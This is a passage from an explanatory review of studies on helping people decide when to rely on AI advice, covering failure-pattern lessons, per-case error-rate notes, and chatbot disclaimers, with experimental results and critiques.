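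### When people and algorithms disagree about similarity

An algorithm also needs a measure of which cases users will treat alike. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag suggest learning it from people's judgements or using a neural network's embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent each input. Embeddings are much easier to obtain, and the researchers consider them reasonable for their purposes. But inputs with similar embeddings may not seem similar to a person.

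Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, show how much the choice of examples can matter. They asked people to decide whether a photograph showed a butterfly or a moth, with one labelled example of each for comparison. People were right 77.5% of the time with randomly chosen examples, but only 60.5% of the time with the examples closest to the photograph in an image classifier's embeddings. The classifier itself was 97.5% accurate.

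The researchers then collected 4,000 human judgements about which of two pictures looked more like a third, and trained a network on both these judgements and the correct labels. Examples chosen with this network's embeddings raised people's accuracy to 95.3%. On chest X-rays, where lay people had to identify pneumonia, switching from the ordinary classifier's examples to the new network's raised accuracy from 63.8% to 79.1%. Random examples gave 65.9%.

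Liu and colleagues studied examples that people could see while deciding, not lessons they had to remember, but a mismatch could do at least as much harm in a lesson because the user will apply it to many later cases. Suppose the football failure in the invented set is a question about which of two players was born first. The example is meant to teach the user about football, but the user concludes that the AI cannot compare dates. If two of the football questions and six of the science questions involve dates, the user will stop relying on the AI for all eight. That corrects two errors and creates six new ones, so the total rises from 14 to 18 even though the example represents the AI's football failures well.

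A contrasting science question about dates that the AI answered correctly might prevent this mistake, but only if the developer foresees it. In the experiment, half of the participants failed to identify the AI's strengths and weaknesses even with contrasting cases and a description. Some may have grouped the questions differently, and others may not have paid attention.

### Errors with blurred boundaries

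The simulated AI made the lesson unusually easy to learn and apply. If an AI is always wrong on football, one failure is enough to show that the user should answer every football question themselves. But if the AI gets 30% of them wrong and the user gets 40% wrong, a user who stops relying on the AI for football will make more errors, even if football is the AI's weakest topic.

Scattered errors also limit the size of the regions the algorithm can find. If every case in a region must have the same correct decision, a region around one failure has to stop before it reaches a case the user should hand to the model. Each lesson then corrects few decisions. SAE-large already had this problem, and a more accurate model is likely to have fewer large regions of error to teach.

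Later tests confirm the difficulty. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran a version of the 2022 algorithm without the strict condition on regions, so the guarantee did not apply. With a real model that detected traffic lights in blurred road images, someone who perfectly followed the advice for ten regions would have been wrong 18.9% of the time. With regions from ordinary clustering, which groups similar images, the error rate would have been 19.0%. On three other datasets, the algorithm was no better than clustering, and on two of them it was slightly worse.

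The researchers also created artificial data with known regions to test whether the algorithm could find them. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match, it scored between 0.01 and 0.04. Their newer algorithm did somewhat better but scored at most 0.17. A developer who relied on either algorithm might teach users a region that does not match the model's real weaknesses, and users could learn it perfectly without making better decisions.

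*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* avoided this problem by using an AI whose weaknesses the researchers already knew. For real language models, *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) concludes that teachable failure patterns exist, but that developers need better automated ways to find them. Even when the researchers knew the pattern, half the participants in the question-answering experiment did not work it out from examples, so Mozannar, Lee and colleagues gave people written descriptions of the regions instead.

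## Road images and exam questions: teaching described failure patterns

A language model wrote the descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues taught in their 2023 experiments. These experiments were closer to normal use than the 2022 experiment because they used real AI models and showed participants the AI's answer.

### From a region to a sentence

The method starts by recording what people do before any teaching. For the first task, 25 people judged whether blurred photographs taken from cars showed a traffic light, first alone and then with the option of pressing a button to use an AI's answer. The researchers trained a model on responses to 400 photographs to estimate which of the remaining photographs people would misjudge and which they would use the AI for.

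Like its 2022 predecessor, the algorithm then searches for regions where people tend to choose wrongly between their own answer and the AI's, whether the AI is weak or strong there. It uses embeddings that place each photograph near pictures with similar captions. The new version also excludes regions that are tiny or very large, and those where a lesson would correct too few errors to be worthwhile.

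To describe a region, a language model receives captions of 15 cases from inside it and 5 from outside, and writes a sentence that tells them apart. The researchers then find two counterexamples, the outside case that fits the sentence best and the inside case that fits it worst, add them to the lists, and ask for a new sentence. In their illustration, the region consists of empty highways at night. The first description didn't say the highways were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The search then found a busy city street at night as a counterexample, and after two rounds the description specified an uncongested highway.

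The outside cases improve the descriptions more than the repeated rounds do. In a separate test, the language model had to name the object that a set of photographs had in common. It described the apple photographs as "fruit" without outside cases and as "apple" with them. Further rounds of counterexamples improved the descriptions only slightly.

The lessons again begin with a practice case and feedback, but users now see the AI's output while answering. They then read a description of the region instead of writing their own rule. The lesson also gives the accuracy of people and of the AI in that region, and advice on whether to rely on the AI there. A gallery shows more cases. At the end, users repeat the lessons whose practice case they got wrong. When the AI was wrong on the practice case, the user sees a failure example and a failure pattern together.

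### Traffic lights in blurred photographs

The AI for the road images was Faster R-CNN, an object detector designed in 2015. It was right on 79% of the test images. Mozannar and colleagues recruited 50 people for each of four versions of the experiment, and each person judged 20 images per condition.

| What people had | Accuracy | How often they chose to use the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.5% | – |
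| AI only | 77.2% | 16.5% |
| AI after practice cases with feedback | 80.4% | 24.4% |
| AI after full lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% |
| AI with advice beside each image | 81.4% | 21.4% |
| AI with full lessons and advice | 79.9% | 66.5% |

The full lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points compared with the AI alone. People also used the AI's answer more often after the lessons, but this alone would not explain the gain. The AI and the people were about equally accurate, so using the AI on more images at random would have left accuracy near 79%. Unless the gain was due to chance, people either chose better when to rely on the AI or got better at seeing traffic lights through the blur, which the lessons let them practise. The researchers did not separately report how often people accepted the AI's right and wrong answers, which would have helped distinguish these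 explanations.

The group that received only practice cases and feedback, without descriptions, is a rough test of examples on their own, though a different algorithm chose its cases. This group's accuracy was 3.2 points higher than that of people with the AI alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was 2.2 points lower than that of the group with full lessons, with a margin of error of almost 4 points. Mozannar and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that their lessons did more than familiarise people with the task, but the data are too imprecise to establish this or to show that a description adds anything to examples.

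The descriptions also look too vague to have guided anyone. One of the ten covered "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits nearly every photograph taken from a car. The researchers asked participants afterwards how they had decided when to use the AI. According to GPT-4's summary of the replies, people who had taken the lessons used the AI when visibility was poor or objects were far away. None of the ten descriptions mentions blur or distance, so people may have learned this sensible rule from the practice cases.

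### Exam questions with GPT-3.5

The second task used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a 2020 collection covering 57 subjects. The AI was GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT. The researchers picked five subjects in which it did unusually well, five in which it did unusually badly and four in between. Participants saw the AI's answer and a one-sentence explanation.

People working alone answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and GPT-3.5 answered 72.9% correctly. With GPT-3.5's help, people scored 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. Showing advice beside each question, without lessons, seemed to do harm, as accuracy was 69.8% and people took six seconds longer per question. However, the drop in accuracy was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

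Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons why the lessons did not help. The AI was much better at the task than the people were, so they should have overruled it on only a few questions. GPT-3.5's explanations also often included a statement that the question could not be answered from the information given, so people already had a warning on individual questions.

Both reasons are plausible, but a third may matter more. Before starting, every participant, including those who took no lessons, read a card about the AI. For the exam questions, the card listed GPT-3.5's accuracy by subject: 42% on global facts, 43% on machine learning and 44% on moral scenarios, but 85% on marketing and 86% on psychology and sociology. The comparison group had therefore already read a list of failure patterns in terms anyone could match to a question, and the lessons mostly described the same subjects.

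The card for the road images was less useful. According to the card, the detector was right on 90% of images with more than five traffic lights, 62% of those with one to four and 86% of those with none. A user who knew how many traffic lights an image contained would not need the detector. Users therefore had more left to learn from the lessons on road images, which could explain why the lessons helped with the road images and not with the exam questions.

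The exam experiment also could not have detected a gain of realistic size. GPT-3.5 was 43% accurate in its three weakest subjects, which made up three fourteenths of the questions. If people answered all of those questions themselves and got half right, instead of accepting its answers, their total score would rise by 1.5 points. The difference between the groups with and without lessons had a margin of error of nearly 5 points.

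### Coverage and error ratio

Two years later, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, set out to explain the failure of the exam lessons. They first checked whether GPT-3.5 had any failure patterns worth teaching. A pattern that accounts for few errors is hardly worth remembering, and one that also fits many right answers will mislead people. They therefore measured two properties of a group of cases:

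coverage = errors in the group ÷ all errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ right answers in the group

In the hundred-case example, the AI made 20 errors, 15 of them in the recognisable group of 20 cases. The group's coverage is 15/20, or 0.75, and its error ratio is 15/5, or 3. The user who extended the lesson to 40 lookalike cases in effect used a broader pattern, with 17.5 errors and 42.5 right answers. Its coverage is higher, about 0.88, but its error ratio is only about 0.41.

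Stringham and colleagues treated a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the AI is wrong at least one time in three. They stress that the right threshold depends on the application, and in medical diagnosis even one error in four might deserve a warning.

Whether users gain by overruling the AI also depends on how often they would be right themselves. In a group of cases with error ratio r, the AI is right 1/(1 + r) of the time. A user who is right on a share u of those cases gains by overruling it only if u is larger than this, which means r is larger than (1 − u)/u. The break-even ratio is 0.67 for a user who is right 60% of the time and about 0.89 for the participants in the exam experiment, who averaged 53%. Users like these would lower their scores if they overruled the AI whenever a pattern just above the 0.5 threshold applied, but such a pattern could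 still be a good reason to look something up.

GPT-3.5 had plenty of patterns to teach by the 0.5 standard, so a lack of patterns does not explain why the lessons failed. All five mathematics subjects in MMLU qualified, as did two of the health subjects, which accounted for 36.7% of its errors on health questions.

### Recovering patterns that are already known

Stringham and colleagues next examined whether the automatic search for patterns was at fault. They already knew which subjects qualified, so they could test whether automatic methods would find those subjects. They applied the same test to MathCAMPS, a collection of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by 49 skills. A language model graded how well the best generated description matched each known pattern, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect match. Its grades agreed closely with a human judge's.

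The simplest method did best. The researchers showed GPT-4o, a 2024 model, all the questions that the tested model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. This method's average grades ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 across seven combinations of model and subject, compared with 2.4 to 3.1 for the region method that Mozannar and colleagues had used. For questions on abstract algebra, the simple prompt produced a description that mentioned field extensions, eigenvectors and cyclic groups. The region method produced "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which is broad enough to cover most of mathematics.

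These grades somewhat overstate how well all the methods work. A method gets credit for describing each known pattern well but loses none for also producing false patterns, which users can't tell from real ones. The known patterns were also simple subject labels. Weaknesses that cut across subjects, such as errors on questions with a negation, may be harder to find.

Stringham and colleagues conclude that poor descriptions may explain why the exam lessons failed. But in their own experiment, they taught users the descriptions from 2023 and found an improvement, which makes this explanation less likely.

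### Predicting errors instead of answering questions

Stringham and colleagues measured whether people could tell when to use the AI, rather than team accuracy. Team accuracy gives users no credit for spotting a likely error if they have no better answer. That must often have been the case in the exam experiment, where people working alone got barely half the questions right.

Twenty participants read 20 exam questions and recorded for each whether they would use GPT-3.5, would not use it or were uncertain. They then learned the descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants gave more correct responses the second time. The average improvement was 0.88 times the standard deviation of the individual improvements (d = 0.88), which is conventionally considered a large effect.

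The two experiments made different comparisons, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In 2023, people without lessons had already read GPT-3.5's accuracy in each subject. The 20 people in the later study apparently had not, since before the lessons they gave the correct response to only 13% of the questions on global facts. After the lessons, they gave it to 87%. Both results would make sense if people can learn a model's weak subjects from a plain list and elaborate lessons add little.

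Part of the improvement also came from the scoring. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the taught descriptions, and the correct response was to recognise this. Nobody could do this before reading the descriptions, so the score on these questions started at 0%. It rose to 63% afterwards. If these questions had the same weight as the others, they added about 16 percentage points to the average improvement. The total improvement was 20 points for participants without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for the rest. People may therefore have become little better, on average, at predicting GPT-3.5's performance on the other 15 questions.

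That average hides large gains and large losses. The table shows four subjects, with the taught description that people probably applied to each.

| Subject | Correct before | Correct after | Description probably applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% | Calculations: the AI tends to fail |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% | Calculations: the AI tends to fail |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% | Calculations: the AI tends to fail |
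| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% | Sociology: the AI tends to succeed |

The drop on moral scenarios is the most worrying. Before the lessons, people expected GPT-3.5 to fail on 16 of 25 such questions, and afterwards on only 3. None of the descriptions mentioned moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues suggest that people took them for sociology, which the lessons had presented as a strength. If so, the lessons led people to over-rely on the model in one of its weakest subjects. The 2023 card would have prevented this mistake because it listed moral scenarios on a separate line.

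With statistics and machine learning, people seem instead to have applied a taught weakness too broadly, and would have rejected the AI's help on questions it could answer. The same description had helped them with elementary mathematics. A description in words narrows the possibilities, but like a single failure example, it still leaves the user to decide where the pattern ends. A developer could test for this before teaching a pattern by asking a few people to sort borderline questions using the description.

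Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions twice, because the study had no group that answered them twice without lessons. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited through the researchers' contacts, and may have tried harder than strangers would. The researchers had first tried crowdworkers, but after rewriting the instructions they were confident in only two of six workers' understanding, and some of the others had given nonsensical reasons for their choices. Users who click through a tutorial may resemble the crowdworkers more than the doctoral students.

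Participants also only stated what they would do. They never received an AI answer to accept or reject, so the study measured part of their mental model and not their reliance. They also could not look anything up, although people who doubt an answer outside the laboratory can. Some crowdworkers in the pilot study assumed they could, and the researchers treated this as a misunderstanding of the task. An experiment in which people could look things up, but doing so took time, could show whether knowing a failure pattern leads them to check the answers most likely to be wrong.

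### When the model changes

A failure pattern describes one model, and developers replace models often. On the school mathematics problems, five skills passed the 0.5 threshold for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o only one skill passed, with 11.2% of the errors. At least four of the five lessons for GPT-3.5 would therefore have been out of date for users of GPT-4o. (The researchers left out one skill because accuracy on it was 0%, although that would be the easiest pattern to teach.)

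An outdated failure pattern takes up space and can also make users' decisions worse. In the hundred-case example, the user who ignored the AI on the group of 20 gained seven right answers, because they could answer 12 of those cases and the AI only 5. If a new version answers 19 of them correctly, a user who still ignores it loses seven right answers. The user may not notice the improvement, because they never consult the AI on those cases.

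The weaknesses of current models have moved away from school arithmetic. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that models misjudged positions, directions or paths in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%.

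The 73% resembles a coverage figure, but a user who expected the model to fail on questions about pictures would usually be wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. If a model gets 97% right and 73% of its errors fall on the 316 questions that include an image, it makes about 12 errors on those questions and answers about 304 correctly, an error ratio of 0.04. By the break-even formula, overruling it on those questions would improve accuracy only for users who are right more than 96% of the time. Some people may manage that on questions this easy, but for most the sensible lesson is to glance at the picture and check the count.

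The test also was not a sample of ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had failed in May or June 2026 and kept only those on which a failure would look absurd. The errors are often inconsistent. The top five models' average fell to about 86% when they had to answer all four versions of a question correctly, over repeated tries. A user who tries a published failure example may therefore get the right answer and conclude that the developer has fixed the problem.

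Some current weaknesses are large enough to teach. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a harder test of visual perception, accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%. Even the best score gives an error ratio of 2.6. On 61.8% of the counting questions, eight models from different companies all failed in each of three runs. A pattern shared by so many models may persist when any one of them is replaced, and users who switch between products could still use what they learned about it.

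A developer cannot simply shorten the list with each new version, though. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models of 2026, did worse than Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colours in the same test. An upgrade may be better overall but worse at some tasks than the model a user had before, so each version needs its own tests.

Google is trying to keep its own test current with a public contest that, according to Rojas, invites people to submit everyday questions the latest models still get wrong. Someone must still turn these failure examples into patterns. Automatic methods would be most valuable here, because sorting errors by hand takes time and the model may change before the work is finished. But having fewer patterns to find did not make the search easier. For GPT-4o's single teachable skill in school mathematics, both the simple prompt and the region method scored 3 out of 5.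 Stringham and colleagues gave that score to descriptions that often omit key details and sometimes mislead.

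## Reviews, satellite images and birds: stating error rates at the moment of decision

A lesson about failure patterns helps only if users remember it and recognise the cases it covers. The exam questions showed how easily people match a case to the wrong pattern. Software can do both the remembering and the recognising for users by showing a note beside each case that fits a pattern. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such notes on 225 online workers.

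### Eight errors in 30 cases

Each participant distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, identified what satellite images showed, or named birds in photographs. The satellite and bird tasks had ten possible answers. For each task, one group worked alone, one saw an AI's answer, and one saw the AI's answer plus a note whenever the case was of a type on which the AI performed poorly. Each group had about 25 people before the researchers excluded 16 participants for failing an attention check or scoring below 10%.

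The researchers simulated the AI, so the results are about people, not any model. Each participant judged 30 cases and saw the AI make eight errors.

| Cases | AI right on | Reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary cases | 19 (95%) | Any | Any | Any |
| 5 from the first weak group | 2 (40%) | Under 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Cactus wrens and house wrens |
| 5 from the second weak group | 1 (20%) | More than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

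A typical note was "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" on a review, or "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time" on the other tasks. The notes gave an error rate for a failure pattern but no examples of failures.

The two weak groups accounted for seven of the AI's eight errors (a coverage of 0.88) and had an error ratio of 7/3, or 2.3. Few real models have weaknesses that a developer could describe this neatly.

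The researchers also told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 22 of the 30 cases, or 73%. They wanted the AI to seem worth using, and a test with 90% true accuracy and enough cases where the AI was weak would have taken too long. Cabrera and colleagues argue that this did not affect the comparison, because people heard the same figure with and without notes. But the inflated figure gave people without notes a reason to follow bad advice, and the notes partly corrected it.

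Notes would also be useful less often in practice than in the test. An AI with these error rates would be 90% accurate overall only if weak cases made up about one in 13 cases, instead of one in three as in the test. The same improvement on weak cases would then add less than a quarter as much to overall accuracy.

### What the notes added

On reviews, people with the AI and notes were about 14 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, who got about 56% right. On birds, the advantage was about 8 points and barely statistically significant. On satellite images, the two groups did not differ detectably, probably because people working alone were already about 90% accurate and could correct the AI's errors without a warning.

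These comparisons measure the combined effect of the AI and the notes. Comparing people who had the AI with notes to people who had it without them isolates the effect of the notes, and that difference was not significant overall in any of the three tasks. The study is therefore evidence that an AI with notes can be better than no AI, but it doesn't establish that adding notes to an AI improves team accuracy.

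The study could easily have missed a real improvement, though. Comparisons between groups had a margin of error of about 8 points on reviews and birds. Notes appeared on a third of the cases, so an 8-point gain overall would have required a gain of about 24 points on those cases, unless the notes also changed decisions on the other cases.

Cabrera and colleagues propose that notes lead people to overrule the AI where a note appears and to rely on it more where none does. The best evidence for the first effect comes from the woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answer without a note did worse on them than people working alone, while people who also saw the note did about as well as those working alone, so the note seems to have undone the harm from bad advice. Notes made no detectable difference on the other five weak groups.

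The evidence for the second mechanism is weaker, although the researchers call it the more consistent effect. The AI was right on 95% of the ordinary cases, so people who relied on it more should have scored higher on them. On ordinary reviews, the AI raised accuracy by about 13 points without notes and 20 points with them, but this 7-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points. The difference was only about 1 point on ordinary satellite images, and it was not significant on ordinary birds either.

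People who saw notes did not differ detectably from those who didn't in how they rated the AI's helpfulness, their trust in it or their willingness to use it again, so disclosing specific weaknesses did not noticeably put them off.

### Users without a better answer

The notes on reviews did not help people correct the AI. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that this is because people can barely tell fake reviews from genuine ones, so even when they know the AI is unreliable on short reviews, they have little basis for overruling it. A warning that the AI confuses two woodpeckers is useful because many people can tell the birds apart by looking closely.

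Participants could have used those notes to do better. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite of its verdict is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's verdict on every review with a note and followed it on the rest would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Participants with notes averaged about 70%, so most evidently did not do this.

This trick would rarely be available outside an experiment. A developer who knew that a two-way classifier was wrong on 80% of exclamatory reviews would program it to reverse those verdicts. The remaining weak groups will tend to be ones where the AI does little better than chance, so reversing its verdict wouldn't help. The user needs another source of a good answer in those cases.

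In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), 72 people predicted whether individuals in American census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000, with advice from a model that was right on 75% of the test cases. Some also saw, for every case, how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. They followed the model more when this number was high, so their trust was better calibrated, but they did not make more correct decisions than the other participants. People working alone were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence, so rejecting its least certain predictions did not help.

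A stronger model can leave people in the same position. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people 28.4%. A warning on those questions would be accurate, but users who responded by answering for themselves would do worse.

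In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind experiment, people and an AI fact-checker both checked 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. People did better on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, getting 71.3% right compared with the AI's 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence but not its reasoning or verdict.

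The human figures are for majority votes among several people, so a single user would probably gain less. But unlike the people predicting incomes, the checkers could research each claim online. A developer can therefore make a warning more useful by providing a way to check the answer, such as a link to the evidence or a second set of labelled woodpecker photographs.

### Cases with no note

Notes on some cases also affect how users judge the cases without notes. In the bird task, a user who took a missing note to mean that the AI was reliable would have been correct, since the AI was right on 95% of the unmarked cases. If the developer had known about the AI's errors on woodpeckers but not on wrens, the same user would have accepted wrong answers on three out of five wrens.

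Researchers who study alarms distinguish how people respond to an alarm from how they respond when there is none. According to *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), the two responses are somewhat independent and have different causes. A note could therefore improve decisions where it appears and make them worse elsewhere, so an experimenter would have to measure decisions in both cases.

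*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) provides clear evidence that people draw reassurance from a missing warning. In the study, 1,568 people said which of 32 news headlines, half of them false, they would consider sharing. One group saw no warnings, while another saw the word "FALSE" stamped on 12 of the 16 false headlines. The stamps reduced willingness to share those headlines from 29.8% to 16.1%, but raised it to 36.2% for the four false headlines without a stamp.

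People reasonably took a missing stamp as evidence that a headline was true, since only four of the 20 unstamped headlines were false, compared with half of the whole set. The inference misled them only about those four.

The warnings still did more good than harm, since people would have shared an average of 3.4 of the 16 false headlines with the stamps and 4.8 without them. But the stamps covered three quarters of the false headlines. If both effects had stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of them would have increased the sharing of false news. This threshold is only rough, because the reassurance might shrink if people knew how few headlines anyone had checked.

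People may draw the same inference from labels that don't indicate whether a claim is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people news posts with images, some of which carried the label "AI-Generated". The labels made people more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled, human-made images and less likely to believe true claims with labelled images. Overall, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

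When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines, people no longer shared unstamped headlines more, presumably because they could see that those had not been checked. A developer could similarly distinguish the kinds of cases where the AI did well in tests from the kinds that have not been tested.

However, an explicit assurance can do harm if it comes from the fallible system itself. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had 152 non-experts look for simulated cancers in mammograms with an aid that flagged only two thirds of the cancers. Some participants saw no message on unflagged images, while others saw one such as "Cancer Absent". Participants missed more cancers on unflagged images than on flagged ones, and the gap was larger when every image had a message. Seeing no message seems to reassure people less than a false all-clear does. But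 nobody worked without the aid, so the experiment can't show whether the absence of a message itself made people miss cancers.

Developers also cannot reliably tell whether their list of weaknesses is complete. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) points out that developers who search for weak groups using labels on the test data must have anticipated the relevant kinds of error. Automatic searches don't require this but can produce false warnings. According to *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), a model that does badly on the cases a search finds often does well on the whole group that fits the description of those cases.

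Language models add a further difficulty, because some of their errors give no sign of uncertainty. *SpanUQ* (2026) presents a method for highlighting the doubtful parts of a model's answer, and warns that users may assume someone has checked the rest. If a model repeats the same false claim every time it answers a question, methods that measure consistency will rate the claim as certain and may leave it unhighlighted.

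### Which cases should get a note

Unlike a lesson, a note shown at the moment of decision doesn't rely on the user's memory. The drivers who forgot the limits in their owner's manual would not have needed to remember them if the car had displayed each limit when it applied. But the software, instead of the user, then has to match cases to patterns.

This is easy for reviews, because a program can count words and exclamation marks. It is harder for birds. The researchers knew which photographs showed woodpeckers, but an app that needs such a warning can't reliably identify the species. It would have to show the warning whenever it named one of the two woodpeckers. The developer would then need to know how often those identifications are wrong, which can differ from how often the app misidentifies real woodpeckers. If the app calls many other birds red-headed woodpeckers, a warning about the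 red-bellied species will send users to the wrong alternative for those birds.

Cabrera and colleagues did not compare notes with lessons. In the 2023 experiments by Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, advice beside each case did no better than lessons. But that advice relied on vague or unreliable patterns, so showing it beside each case could not have helped much.

Too many notes may also lead people to ignore them all. Cabrera and colleagues cite research on alert fatigue and recommend limiting notes to weaknesses that are common or have serious consequences. Accuracy rose over the 30 cases among people who saw notes on reviews and birds, but the researchers never removed the notes, so it is unclear whether people would remember the weaknesses without them.

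A model card or printed manual cannot provide this kind of help because it is the same for every case. It can tell users that the AI confuses two woodpecker species, but it can't show that warning only beside photographs of woodpeckers. It can still give product developers the error rates they need to write the notes shown beside cases. Where people can recognise a group of cases that the AI handles poorly but software cannot, teaching users about that group beforehand may be the only option.

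## Chatbots: general warnings and examples of false answers

The developer of a bird app can write a warning about woodpeckers because the app does only one job. People ask chatbots about almost anything, so a chatbot's developer can seldom say how often it is wrong on a particular question. Many companies instead show the same notice in every conversation. ChatGPT's reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

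Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies relevant to how people respond to hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs, and ran no experiment of their own. They were interested in chatbots that organisations offer to their customers, patients or staff, but found few studies of these and relied mostly on related ones, such as experiments on AI-assisted search and quizzes.

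The review separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance. People can doubt an answer and still use it, or check it and miss the error. All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism, so when a warning has no effect, it is usually unclear whether people failed to doubt the answer, failed to check it or checked it badly.

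Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, and that describing where an AI tends to fail looks more promising. They offer little evidence for the second conclusion. One of their two examples is the experiment with reviews, satellite images and birds, in which adding notes to the AI's answers did not detectably raise overall accuracy. The review's table of interventions includes no failure examples.

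### Notices beside the answer

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's notice on 186 medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses for three written cases, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students switched diagnoses 15.9% of the time when the notice was prominently displayed and 15.3% when it was not.

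The researchers had made every case ambiguous, so the experiment measured how much students relied on the advice, not whether they relied on it appropriately. Few students followed the advice even without the notice, which left little room for the notice to have an effect. The students may also have already known the notice from using ChatGPT. The estimate is imprecise, since the odds of switching with the notice could have been anywhere from about half to two and a half times as high as without it.

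Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both kinds of error. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and to count the beans or sweets in two photographs of jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers showed good and bad advice about equally often, so the results don't reflect how often the model errs.

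One group saw the plain advice. A second group saw the advice followed by a disclaimer reminding users to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. A third saw the advice with words highlighted where the model's uncertainty was high, and a fourth saw reasoning without the final answer. In the table, participants followed the advice on a jar if they moved more than halfway from their first estimate towards the suggested number.

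| Advice | Over-reliance, logic | Under-reliance, logic | Over-reliance, jars | Under-reliance, jars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| With the final answer left out | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the logic questions, leaving out the answer and highlighting clearly reduced over-reliance, but under-reliance seemed to rise. Only the disclaimer was associated with less of both. People who saw plain advice followed it 66% of the time when it was right and 56% when it was wrong, a gap of 10 percentage points. With the disclaimer, the gap was 27 points. On the jars, it was 19 points without the disclaimer and 21 with it.

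The disclaimer's success on the logic questions is weak evidence. Bo and colleagues tested for an improvement in appropriate reliance 12 times across the two tasks, and this was the only significant result (p = 0.04). Chance could easily produce one such result in 12 tests. The disclaimer also did not detectably improve people's final answers. One reason may be that only 36% of first answers to the logic questions were right. The researchers counted switching from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance, so some of the over-reliance that the disclaimer prevented would not have affected whether the final answer was right.

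If the benefit is real, it may not last. Participants saw the disclaimer on four questions in about ten minutes, while regular chatbot users see the same words every day. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore disclaimers, and suggest showing them only where errors are especially likely, which would turn them into notes about a failure pattern.

### An instruction to stay sceptical

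A developer could also tell users more forcefully to question each answer. The image-sorting experiment in *Interacting with fallible AI* tested this with invented advice. Even the neutral description said the AI might make some errors, so the experiment compared a mild warning with a strong one. The strong warning added that some errors would be obvious to people and that intuition was a useful guide to the others.

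Participants sorted 216 images alone and, on another day, 216 with advice. The researchers measured how well each person told the two categories apart with a standard index called d′ (0 means guessing, and higher is better). On average, advice raised d′ by 0.89 in the mildly warned group and by 0.85 in the strongly warned group. When the advice was right, the strongly warned group gained 0.13 less from it than the mildly warned group did. When it was wrong, the strongly warned group lost about 0.07 less, a difference small enough to be chance.

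The overall difference in performance is too small to be sure that the instruction made it worse, as the researchers conclude, and the effect was not consistent. The instruction seemed to help people who sorted geometric shapes in a laboratory but harm those who sorted the same kind of shapes online. The evidence is stronger that it worsened performance when the advice was right. This loss matters more than its size suggests because about 80% of the advice was right.

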